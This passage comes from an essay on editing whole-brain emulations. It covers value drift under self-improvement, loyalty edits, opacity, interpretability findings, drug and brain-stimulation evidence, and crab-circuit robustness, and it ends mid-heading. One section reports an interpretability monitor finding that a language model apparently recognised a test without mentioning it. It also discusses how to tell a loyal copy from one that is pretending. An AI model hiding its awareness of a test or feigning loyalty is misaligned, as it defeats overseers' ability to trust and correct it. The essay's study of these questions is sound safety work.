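They hope the gains would come faster than the damage. The improved emulations might become clever enough to work out how to improve themselves without changing their values any more, and might do so before those values had moved very far. Long gaps between rounds would help, because each generation would have time to refine the method. Alternatively, the emulations could stop after a modest improvement and use their extra intelligence for something else, such as designing a safe AI.

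No one has estimated either rate, so it is unknown whether the gains would prevail. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) identifies the ease of modifying minds as a major influence on how quickly digital minds could exploit their advantages, but that ease is what is in dispute. According to one supporter, Hanson wasn't very confident that such a search would fail, though he doubted that it would change emulated society dramatically.

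The plan also depends on caution from people who are unlikely to be the most cautious, because anyone who ran this search on themselves would have to be comfortable making large numbers of psychologically broken copies. Pausing between rounds works only if everybody who could run the search agrees to pause, which is why supporters want either heavy regulation or a single owner of the technology. An emulation whose values had already changed might also see nothing wrong with its new ones. Bostrom's panel of unedited copies would give some protection against this, provided the cleverer copies still listened to it.

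### Whether drugs are precise enough

Readers of Bostrom's book have raised two objections that apply to crude editing in general. One is that drugs are far too blunt for the job he gives them. People who worry about the values of a very powerful AI fear subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong idea of human happiness that leads to something dreadful when the AI pursues it on a huge scale. It is hard to imagine a drug that would correct such an error. If researchers understood values well enough to design one, they would probably have solved the whole problem already.

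This objection seems correct, and Bostrom leaves open whether emulation modulation could be precise enough to be safe as the emulation became superintelligent. But most uses of an edited emulation wouldn't need that precision. An employer who wanted a calmer or keener worker would only need to strengthen or weaken a motive, as the sex tweak does. Crude edits could therefore change a workforce a lot even if they couldn't instill an exact set of values. A less scrupulous employer might also not mind the side effects.

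The other objection extends James Miller's point that evolution protected brains only against natural disturbances. Values may be especially vulnerable to unnatural ones, since a couple of pills or a small tumour might make a pacifist abandon pacifism.

Supporters of blind search reply that brains survive some very unnatural changes. Some people live fairly normal lives after surgeons remove one hemisphere, and electrical stimulation can improve a few narrow skills. But surgeons mostly perform this surgery on children, whose brains can still reorganise, and it leaves the cells in the other hemisphere working as before. A global parameter change may leave no unaffected part to compensate.

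The objection gives a good reason to expect a very high failure rate, but Shulman already assumes one. His argument would fail only if helpful edits were so rare that nobody could afford to find one, or if the harm appeared so slowly that nobody could afford to test for it. The second possibility is more worrying, given what a year of testing might cost.

### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as something like a small file, which could stay the same while everything else changed. Hanson doubts that values separate so easily from the rest of a large mind. As parts of the mind adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge, and detecting and correcting this could take a lot of effort.

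If he is right, operators couldn't edit an emulation's loyalty without changing other traits. Blind search could still work, because they would only have to find a variant that was more loyal and still did its job well, and they could test for both. The links between traits would make such variants rarer and raise the risk of changing something that nobody thought to test.

Hanson also argues that making minds much more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility, because genes and culture have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams and we are already well adapted to this. Algernon's law rests on the same reasoning, and Hanson's argument has the same weakness when the editor wants something evolution didn't select for. Human loyalty evolved among people who were mostly not close relatives and who often did better by holding something back. Selection would have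 done little to favor someone who would happily be deleted fifty times a day for the good of identical copies. The absence of such people therefore doesn't show that they would be less agile, though they might be, and only experiments could settle it.

Hanson also questions whether anyone would need such devotion. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including when it would end, and property rights and contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wants from loyalty. Hanson accepts that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, but he sees no reason for this to lead to much larger groups. If he is right, there is less incentive to make the most extreme edits to motives, but the incentive to search for better skills remains. He doesn't discuss Shulman's drug-like edits in the post.

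Shulman's groups would keep returning to a single central version. Hanson's most useful objection for anyone planning such a search is that when copies adapt to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

This limits training, because what a copy learns is stored across synapses that differ from those of every other copy. It limits crude edits less, because they are simple enough to write down. If one team found that 5 per cent more of some receptor helped with concentration, and another found a change that reduced fatigue, anyone could try both on a fresh copy. The two changes might clash, and some edits would work only on the person they were tested on. The others could spread to unrelated emulations, as Shulman expected, even if nobody found out why they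 worked.

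## The view that an emulation would not stay opaque

Hanson and Shulman disagree about how far crude edits would go, but both assume that operators will have a working emulation they don't understand. Byrnes doubts that anyone will be in that position. He thinks researchers will have to find out what a brain's parts are for before they can make a copy work, and that by then they will be able to change the copy far more than Hanson or Shulman supposes.

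He would prefer an emulation that stayed opaque. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he imagines a file that perfectly simulates one very clever and kind adult and can do nothing else. Its owners could run many copies at high speed and give them plenty of time to work out how to build advanced AI safely. If the file broke whenever anyone altered it, nobody could turn the copies into something more dangerous.

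### Why a copy might not work until someone understood it

Hanson and Byrnes agree that the first step is to map the wiring of a human brain and collect as much other data about it as possible. On Hanson's route, researchers then measure how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, and run the model. On Byrnes's route, they work out what the parts do for the animal, take any further measurements they need, and only then build the emulation. Byrnes's eight examples are pieces of biology that would make Hanson's route fail.

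While an infant suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, fire together every few minutes. Each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes the milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions link these cells, so nobody knew how they fired in sync. Although the cells were unusually easy to reach and researchers knew exactly what they wanted to explain, researchers needed decades to reproduce the bursts from the properties of the cells. In their 2008 model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals drift through the surrounding tissue.

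Someone who knew what these cells did could replace them with a line or two of code that released a pulse every few minutes during suckling. But a person who built a model up from the cells, without having heard of the pulses, wouldn't notice if the model failed to produce them.

Another example is taste aversion, in which an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new learns to avoid that food. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in 2015. A new taste starts two chemical changes in neurons of the insular cortex, a region that handles taste. Both begin within half an hour, and one wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. Experimenters who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the past few seconds might be unable to make sense of their measurements of these cells. An emulation could do without taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects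 that ordinary thinking uses similar mechanisms. He finds a concept easier to recall if he was thinking about it three hours ago than if he last used it yesterday, and an emulation without that kind of memory might be a poor scientist.

Metabotropic receptors are probably the most important example. Many of the brain's receptors let ions flow into a cell, which is easy to model. A metabotropic receptor instead sets off a chain of chemical reactions that can change almost anything inside the cell over almost any period, including its learning rules and which genes are active. People building an emulation without a theory of what mattered would have to trace these chains experimentally in every type of neuron that has them.

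Byrnes suspects that listing the brain's parts is about as big a job as understanding their combinations. The obvious objection is that a brain combines a few kinds of part in many ways, which would make listing them easier, but he thinks the parts are too varied for that. In the thalamus, for instance, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three runs backwards. He also argues that the brain has at most a few thousand functional components, since about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify all of them and build the rest of the body too. But the same genes also have to specify the low-level parts, so this limit applies to both jobs and doesn't show which is smaller.

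The story of the oxytocin cells supports a slightly weaker conclusion than Byrnes draws. The modellers needed to know that the cells fired together every few minutes to tell a good model from a bad one, but they didn't need to know that the bursts made milk flow. Builders need something to check each part against, and recordings of a living brain could provide that without any theory of the part's purpose.

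For a human brain, though, such recordings will be scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to map ever larger brains while recording only a small share of their cells. They add that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, so researchers will also need to switch cells on and off and see what changes. Researchers who did that for every type of cell in the brain would learn a great deal about what each type was for. So Byrnes may well be right about the human case, even if understanding isn't strictly necessary.

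One reader of his essay proposed a way to avoid the problem. Experimenters would film and measure everything a mouse did, then train an artificial network to move a digital mouse in the same way. The network would be opaque, and nobody would have to study any receptors to build it, but it would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### What understanding would allow

Byrnes thinks two experiments with a reverse-engineered emulation would be extremely dangerous. Somebody might train a new mind with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or replace the inborn human drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price.

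Both are much more than tweaks, and the first would create a new mind. A mind that started with the larger cortex would wire it up through experience, as a child does, and would need something like a childhood. At the computing prices given earlier, eighteen subjective years would cost about $1.3 billion to $6.3 billion even for a brain of normal size, although engineers who understood the learning algorithm could probably run it much more cheaply than a cell-by-cell copy.

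Changing the drives of an existing adult would be quicker but less complete. Someone who had wanted friends for thirty years would presumably keep the habits and beliefs formed in that time, and would shift gradually towards the new goal as further learning replaced them.

The oxytocin example also applies to the "spaghetti code" of the lower brain, which Hanson and Smigrodzki discussed. An engineer who knows what a tangled cluster of cells outputs, and when, can replace the whole cluster without untangling it. If most drives are like the milk reflex, replacing them mainly requires answering hundreds or thousands of questions of the form "what is this for?" Byrnes spends his working days on such questions and finds them fairly tractable, though he admits he may be deluded.

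He is more modest about intelligence. In the discussion under his essay, he guesses that a re-implemented human learning algorithm might already be close to the best there is. He thinks that leaving out the sense of smell to save some computing, changing the motivations and improving the architecture might together yield less than a tenfold gain. Going far beyond human ability would take far more computing power.

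An emulation can be opaque in its design, its contents, or both, since even a reverse-engineered one would keep the person's memories in unreadable tables. Byrnes's two experiments require understanding only the design. An editor who understood how the cortex learns could enlarge it without being able to find any of the memories in it.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson expects people's motives and abilities to stay familiar because understanding of the brain will be limited. He compares this with evolution, which mostly left the brain's old systems alone and wrapped new modules around them. If researchers learned how the whole brain is organised, that reason would no longer apply, and much of his forecast about an emulated economy would lose its support.

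### A working emulation as a laboratory

Even if Byrnes is wrong about the order and an opaque emulation comes first, it might not stay opaque for long, because it would give its owners a better way to study the brain than neuroscientists have ever had.

Research on the fly brain gives a small preview of how an emulation could be studied. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on the model that Eon Systems later connected to a simulated body. Each of the model's 127,400 neurons fires when the signals reaching it add up to more than a threshold.

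The team switched on the neurons that taste sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired reliably in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's real wiring. They then tested the 200 neurons that responded most strongly to sugar, activating each one alone and silencing each in turn. Of these, 47 could drive MN9 on their own, and 14 of those also noticeably weakened its firing when silenced.

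To check the model against living flies, the team used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in the brain's main feeding region, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 of these types would make the proboscis lift, and 10 did. Of the other 95, only 4 did. The predictions were 95 per cent correct, but guessing "no movement" every time would have been 87 per cent correct, so 10 out of 11 is the more impressive figure. Across all 164 predictions the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments, or 84 per cent excluding these 106.

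Some of the predictions were new. Researchers had suggested that one group of taste neurons, which respond to weak salt among other things, helped to attract flies. In the model, those neurons suppressed MN9, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar. Living flies behaved the same way.

The model's mistakes also helped Shiu and colleagues learn about a real cell type. Usnea cells matter a lot for feeding in real flies but hardly at all in the model. The team suspected that these cells signal with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. They suppressed a gene that cells need for processing neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, and the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

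Owners of an accurate human emulation would have an advantage over Shiu's team, because they could skip tests on a living animal and treat each result as a fact about the copied brain. The experiments would be fairly cheap. At $8,000 to $40,000 per subjective hour, a thousand one-minute silencing tests would cost about $130,000 to $670,000. They could be finished in a day, whereas Smigrodzki's neuroscientist needs at least six months for one altered mouse.

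But a fly's taste reflex is a very favourable case, because only a few steps separate known sensory cells from a known muscle. A trait like patience has no known muscle to measure. Tests of the slow chemistry that Byrnes expects builders to miss would also cost much more. Taste aversion, for example, takes about eight hours to unfold, so a single run would cost between $64,000 and $320,000, and a thousand runs up to $320 million.

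Other fly research gives him some support. The Transmitter reports that Srinivas Turaga's group at the Janelia Research Campus built 50 models of the fly's visual system from its wiring map. The map didn't determine how the neurons behaved, so the group required every model to see as well as a fly does. The models' activity then matched almost all the findings of 26 earlier studies of living flies. Knowing what the circuit was for supplied information that the map lacked.

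Without such knowledge, wiring is a weaker guide. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford found that cell types that share some inputs often responded differently to what the fly saw. Clandinin compares these models to a pointillist painting, which shows a scene from a distance but only dots up close. John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, points out that most published models have made predictions about simple functions that researchers already understood.

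### What complete access has taught researchers

Long before anyone has a human emulation, researchers can practise on systems that they can already copy, pause and take apart completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried this with an exact simulation of the 6502, a 1970s chip closely related to the one in the Commodore 64. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, and engineers know what they all do. Jonas and Kording ran three old video games on the simulated chip and studied it with the methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

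In one experiment they removed the transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, from starting. Those transistors did small, general jobs that the game happened to need, though a neuroscientist might have thought they were specific to it. The other methods also found patterns in the data without revealing how the chip carried out its instructions. So a silencing experiment like Shiu's can identify neurons that a behaviour requires without showing what they contribute. Unlike a chip, a brain learns, but the problem of interpretation seems likely to be worse in a brain.

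Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison, because nobody designs their contents. Their makers wrote the learning algorithm, but what a network learns in training is stored in billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can read every number, record every signal exactly and rerun any step as often as they like. This access has not ended the networks' opacity, which suggests that access alone would not be enough for an emulation either.

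For years, artificial neural networks seemed opaque. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata recalls two attempts from 2023 to explain a language model's neurons. In one, by the AI company Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't guess its function. In the other, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7 per cent of the neurons made sense on the most generous measure. Researchers had also found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons. If so, nobody could read a network without first separating those concepts.

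Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that he and others misread the evidence. When he retrained an early image network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, the neurons in its last layer went from almost entirely unreadable to almost entirely readable. He has also audited a modern language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these signals have one main function and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain mysterious. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one function.

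His colleagues have since tested part of it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of an open language model and write a short description of each one they studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish random text from passages that made the neuron fire, with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, the team switched neurons off and replaced them with simulations based on the descriptions. For strong signals, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

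Research at Anthropic also supports this view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, so changing one or two seldom made a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that a brain's memories are hopelessly mixed up with everything else, although brains may mix them more thoroughly than these models do.

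Understanding each part of a system does not explain how the parts work together. Someone who could read every neuron in a language model, for example, would still have to explain how up to hundreds of thousands of them together produced one word. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each step to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

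Partly for reasons like this, two of the leading teams have stopped making a full explanation their main goal. Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse engineering for narrower, practical problems (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025). Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The Anthropic team had aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could make AI safer within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour as it happens and finding its cause.

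Lindsey gives urgency as one reason. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less by reading their output. A complete account of a network's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into words has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do this. One copy of a language model is trained to describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and another to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. The closer the match, the more the description must have captured. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method turned up cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team doesn't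 consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

A tool like that would be very valuable to the owners of an emulation, who would otherwise struggle to tell a loyal copy from one that was pretending. They might learn what a mind was planning well before they knew how it worked. But the method would be hard to apply to an emulation, because it relies on an efficient algorithm for training copies of the network on huge numbers of examples, and nobody knows how to train an emulated brain that way.

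### How long opacity could last

Artificial networks suggest that someone who understands a system's design can make large changes to it without understanding much of its contents. AI companies have made their models much more capable year after year, while understanding very little of what was inside them, by running a known learning algorithm with more computing power and data. Byrnes's experimenter would do roughly the same with a tenfold cortex. So an emulation would lose its protection from large changes once someone worked out the brain's learning algorithms and main drives, which could happen long before anyone could read a person's memories.

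The main argument for a short wait is that research would be fast. Researchers would have an exact copy to experiment on and AI agents to do much of the labour, as Tigges's team did. The emulations could also do research, since a population of clever, sped-up people with time to solve the problem of safe AI would have time to study their own brains. The safe situation that Byrnes wishes for would therefore be unstable even if someone achieved it. He guesses that any period with emulations but without other brain-like AI would last at most a couple of years. His guess assumes that people build emulations by reverse engineering, in which case the results would leak or be published and others would use them.

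There is also evidence that understanding an emulation would take a long time. Neuroscientists have known the wiring of a circuit of about thirty neurons in the lobster's stomach for decades, but according to *The Idea of the Brain*, a book that Byrnes quotes, they still can't fully explain how it works. The same neuron can behave quite differently in different lobsters. Those researchers had to work with living tissue, which is slow, and an emulation would remove that obstacle. But Jonas and Kording didn't face it either, and their methods still failed on a chip with 3,500 transistors, because more experiments don't help much until somebody has the right idea of what to look for.

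Someone might also keep an emulation opaque on purpose. Another reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that an advanced AI could reverse-engineer a brain, scramble the resulting emulation so that nobody else could understand it, and then be deleted. If nobody kept the notes, this would produce the unalterable file Byrnes would like. Byrnes doubts that such secrets would last long, since even a careful project can't control what others do once they know the method.

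It seems reasonable to guess that the brain's design would stay opaque for a few years after the first working emulation. That period could be zero if Byrnes is right that understanding has to come before emulation, or decades if the brain is closer in difficulty to the circuit that controls the lobster's stomach than to the fly's taste reflex. During that period, operators would have to rely on crude methods, and the obvious one to try first is the one doctors already use on living brains.

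## What drug-like changes to a whole brain can do

An emulation's equivalent of a drug is a global parameter change. Operators pick one class of synapse or cell, *k*, and multiply one of its properties by the same number throughout the brain. If the property is synaptic strength, every synapse in class *k* goes from strength *w* to (1 + *a*) × *w*, and the operators change nothing else. The number *a* is the dose. With *a* = 0.05 those synapses become 5 per cent stronger, with *a* = −0.2 they become 20 per cent weaker, and with *a* = −1 they stop working, much as if a drug had blocked them completely. The property could also be how easily a type of neuron fires, or how quickly a type of synapse changes with experience.

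If one synapse is twice as strong as another in its class, it is still twice as strong after a drug-like change. This limits what such a change can do to memories and beliefs.

### What software adds to a drug

Real drugs often do more than the formula describes. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe to keep people with narcolepsy awake, slows the reabsorption of dopamine, affects norepinephrine, raises glutamate in some regions and lowers GABA in others, according to *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023). Anyone who takes it gets all of these changes in fixed proportions. Operators of an emulation could make just one of them, confine it to one region, or alter a receptor type for which chemists have no selective drug.

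Researchers could also set the dose exactly in an emulated brain and apply it at full strength immediately. In a drug trial, they have to wait for the drug to reach its peak in the blood, which takes about two hours for methylphenidate (Ritalin) and three and a half for modafinil.

Operators could end the treatment in two ways. Setting the parameter back to its old value would stop the drug but would not undo what the copy had learned or suffered in the meantime. Restarting from the saved state would produce a copy that had never had the drug, which could also serve as the untreated control.

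The main limitation is that people can adjust only what the emulation's makers included. If the makers left out part of a cell's chemistry, nobody can adjust it. To imitate a particular antidepressant, someone would also need to know what it does to each type of cell, or find an equivalent by trial and error.

### What stimulants do for healthy people

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of modafinil, methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine. In each, well-rested adults took a single dose or a placebo and then did tests of memory, attention or self-control. The effects are given in standard deviations, so they can be compared directly with the human range.

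Modafinil raised scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 55th percentile. Methylphenidate raised them by 0.21, which would move the same person to about the 58th. Methylphenidate helped most with recall (0.43) and with sustained attention, the ability to keep concentrating on a dull task (0.42). Either gain would move an average person to about the 66th percentile. Neither drug made people noticeably better at switching between rules.

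The team concluded that dextroamphetamine doesn't improve cognition, but their data don't establish that. Their estimate for it was also 0.21, though the studies of it disagreed so much that the true average could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.47. The other averages may be too high, because the team couldn't extract usable data from 22 more papers, many of which had found no effect.

*Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, compared caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil with computer training, exercise and sleep, and concluded that the drugs were no more effective. Modafinil helps people much more when they haven't slept, but operators would have little use for that benefit because they could start every copy from a well-rested state.

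Most of these studies used fairly simple tests. Bowman and colleagues tested how the same three drugs affect people working on a harder task, the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses items of different weights and values to pack the most value into a bag with a weight limit. Forty adults aged 18 to 35 came in four times, at least a week apart, and took each drug once and a placebo once, in varying order. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had taken on a given visit. On each visit they attempted eight problems twice each.

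The drugs made people try harder, but not do better. On methylphenidate, participants spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. They also moved items in or out of the bag about six more times per problem on methylphenidate and about seven more times on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants found the best answer about half the time with or without a drug, and they packed very slightly less value with one.

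Each move also achieved less on the drugs, a drop about as large as if the problem had been 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. Bowman and colleagues traced this to the first full bag people packed. It had less in common with the best solution when they were on the drugs, as though they had chosen items more randomly, and they then spent a long time rearranging it.

A stimulant would probably make an emulated worker more productive at dull work that depends on persistence, but it might not help, or might do slight harm, where the worker needs a good plan.

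### Why the same dose helps one person and harms another

The drugs affected people in the knapsack trial very differently, which the averages don't show. Participants who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's results on the placebo and on a drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Random variation between sessions would pull extreme scorers back towards the average, but it wouldn't normally carry them past it. With only 40 people, though, the size of the reversal is uncertain.

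The usual explanation for such differences is an inverted U. Performance improves as dopamine and norepinephrine rise to some best level, then worsens beyond it. Suppose the best level is 1 and the loss in performance is the square of the distance from it. A drug that raises levels by 20 per cent takes someone from 0.8 to 0.96 and cuts their loss from 0.04 to 0.0016. It takes someone who started at 1 to 1.2, which raises their loss from 0 to 0.04. It takes someone who started at 1.1 to 1.32, which raises their loss from 0.01 to about 0.10.

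This would explain why stimulants help people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, who seem to have low levels of these transmitters, more than they help other people. Roberts and colleagues suggest it also explains why results in healthy people are inconsistent. Mice show a similar pattern. In *Pharmacological characterisation of the effort for reward task* (2023), a middle dose of amphetamine made mice complete more trials for a reward, but a dose about three times as high made them slower to start.

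The best level may also differ between abilities. Researchers have proposed that the best dose of methylphenidate varies in this way, with medium or high doses best for working memory and attention. An edit that improved concentration could therefore take a copy past its best level for another ability.

If the inverted U is right, the most a person can gain from each dial depends on how far they started from its best level. Somebody already at that level can't gain anything, and by Algernon's law most people should be fairly close to it. The people employers most want to copy may be closer still, as the results of the better knapsack players suggest.

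However, operators have an advantage over doctors. A doctor wants a drug that helps most patients, and has to guess how a new patient will respond. Bowman and colleagues couldn't predict individual responses from four standard cognitive tests, and people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, although the two drugs work in similar ways. Operators need only one person whom the edit helps, and can find the right dose by testing it on copies of that person. The average effect in a drug trial therefore probably understates what operators could achieve by adjusting a single setting.

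### How clinicians find settings by trial

Clinicians find the right dose of deep brain stimulation largely by trial and error, as the operators of an opaque emulation would for a drug-like change. After surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, clinicians choose which contacts on the electrodes to use and the strength, length and frequency of the electrical pulses. The treatment adds current at one spot instead of scaling a property everywhere, so it is a poor model of a global change's effects.

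*Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for parkinson's disease* (July 2026) describes one centre where clinicians start stimulation five to seven days after surgery, at a standard 130 pulses a second. Clinicians there and at a rehabilitation clinic then adjust the strength, along with the patient's medication, for several weeks. At three months they test the electrode contacts again to find the most effective one. Tuning takes longer for depression, because mood changes slowly. In the Dutch trial behind *Deep brain stimulation modulates directional limbic connectivity in major depressive disorder* (2025), clinicians saw patients every two weeks and adjusted the settings for up to a year.

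Nobody knows the best deep brain stimulation settings for epilepsy, according to *A comprehensive review of deep brain stimulation for drug-resistant epilepsy* (July 2026). Many centres use the settings from an early successful trial, and no later trial has shown that each setting is the best choice.

In *Validation of automated image-guided programming in STN-DBS for Parkinson's disease* (May 2026), Umemura, Mizuno and colleagues in Japan tested whether software could replace some of this work. Their 13 patients were stable on settings that experts had refined by hand. A program used scans of each patient's brain to calculate new settings meant to stimulate one small nucleus and avoid a neighbouring structure. Only the shape of the electrical field changed, while the strength and timing of the pulses stayed the same.

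Four patients got worse soon after the switch. One became rigid and unable to move, and their score on a standard scale of motor symptoms, where higher is worse, rose from 20 to 42. The symptoms soon improved when the team restored the old settings. Eight others went back to the old settings by themselves within a week, and one kept the new ones because they made speech easier. In a second attempt, meant to avoid different structures, all 13 went back to the old settings.

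The comparison put the software at a disadvantage, since it had one attempt to match settings that the experts had already refined. *Probabilistic mapping of the antiparkinsonian effects of pallidal deep brain stimulation* (2025) mentions another trial, in which a different program did no worse than clinicians. Still, nearly all the patients in the first comparison preferred settings that someone had adjusted by watching them respond, even though the software had a good map and a correct idea of the target.

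The map of patients' responses in that 2025 study has several separate peaks and troughs, so anyone who adjusts settings step by step and stops when no small change helps may end up on a minor peak. A contact's distance from the single best point explained only 22 per cent of the differences in outcome, while the whole map explained 72 per cent.

Researchers have also tried using an algorithm to do the trial and error. The usual method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a curve to the results so far, estimates how uncertain the curve is at each point, and uses both to choose the next setting. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to tune deep brain stimulation in rats that had to work out which of two rules currently earned them food. Earlier tests had shown that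 stimulation made rats respond about 59 milliseconds faster without making more mistakes, and that the effect disappeared when the current stopped. Over 775 trials per rat, the algorithm adjusted the strength of the current. It found a setting that speeded up every animal, but the gains were about as large as those from the best standard settings.

The search worked, but it took hundreds of trials to set one parameter, and the result was not much better than the obvious choice. It took so long partly because the effects were small compared with the ordinary variation between trials. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, collected published effects of drugs and brain stimulation and found that most were smaller than half a standard deviation. In their simulations, standard algorithms often failed when the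 effect was below 0.3 standard deviations, because they kept testing the extreme ends of the range, where they had the least information. A modified algorithm worked for effects as small as 0.1.

### A crab's stomach in warm water

The clearest evidence about global changes comes from the Jonah crab, whose nervous system naturally warms and cools with the sea. The water it lives in ranges from below 4°C to more than 25°C. Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University studies the crab's version of the lobster stomach circuit that neuroscientists still can't fully explain. Three groups of neurons in the circuit fire in turn, and they must fire in the right order for the stomach muscles to work properly.

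Warming is a harsher test than a drug because it speeds up the processes in a cell by different amounts. A process's Q10 is the factor by which it speeds up over 10°C. Most of the ion channels that produce nerve signals have a Q10 between 2 and 3. Warming from 7°C to 23°C speeds up a process with a Q10 of 2 about 3 times and one with a Q10 of 3 about 5.8 times, so their relative speed nearly doubles. If all the processes had the same Q10, the circuit would run faster but keep the same relative timing.

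In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) warmed the crab's pyloric circuit, which drives rhythmic stomach movements, from 7°C to 23°C. The rhythm got faster, but each group of neurons kept firing at the same point in the cycle. At higher temperatures the rhythm becomes irregular and then fails, which Marder's group calls a crash. The rhythm usually recovers when the circuit cools.

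Neural rhythms crash at different temperatures and in different ways from crab to crab. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the neurons that set the pace of one rhythm. These neurons behaved much the same in every crab up to 23°C, but above that some sped up, some slowed down and many stopped. Kushinsky, Morozova and Marder (2019), in *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms*, warmed living crabs to 28°C and found that the heartbeat also failed at a temperature that varied between animals.

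This is probably because many different combinations of settings produce the same rhythm. A modelling study from May 2026, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, built a collection of simulated circuits that all fired in the same order with similar timing. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 parameters varied over more than 94 per cent of the allowed range. Circuits like these look alike in normal conditions, so an observer can't tell which is closest to failing.

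Blocking a single type of channel is closer to what a drug does, or to a global change with *a* = −1. Blocking one such channel also had very different effects in different crabs, according to *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response to temperature* (2024), probably because some animals' circuits depend on it more than others' do.

Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, tested two global changes together. They put circuits from 29 crabs in normal, acidic or alkaline saline and then warmed them. At low temperatures the acid and alkali hardly changed the rhythm's timing, but the circuits in them failed sooner as they warmed. At 23°C all 15 circuits in normal saline were still working properly, while two of the eight in acid and two of the six in alkali were not.

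This is direct evidence for Yudkowsky's idea that each change reduces a brain's tolerance for the next. It also shows that operators could easily miss the loss, because a copy with one harmless-looking edit might pass every test until somebody added another.

But a second change can sometimes undo the harm from the first. A different stomach rhythm stops after only 3°C of warming, and *Neuromodulation to the Rescue* (2015) showed that increasing the chemical signals the circuit receives from other neurons restored it. Operators could therefore repair the damage from one edit with another, if they knew or could find the right one.

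A rhythm-producing circuit of about thirty neurons is very different from a human mind, and the comparison may also be too encouraging. Evolution had reason to protect crabs against warming, but not to protect people against a 20 per cent increase in one type of receptor. The findings most likely to carry over are that tolerance ends abruptly, that its limit differs between individuals, and that normal behaviour gives little warning that the limit is near.

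### Thirty dials

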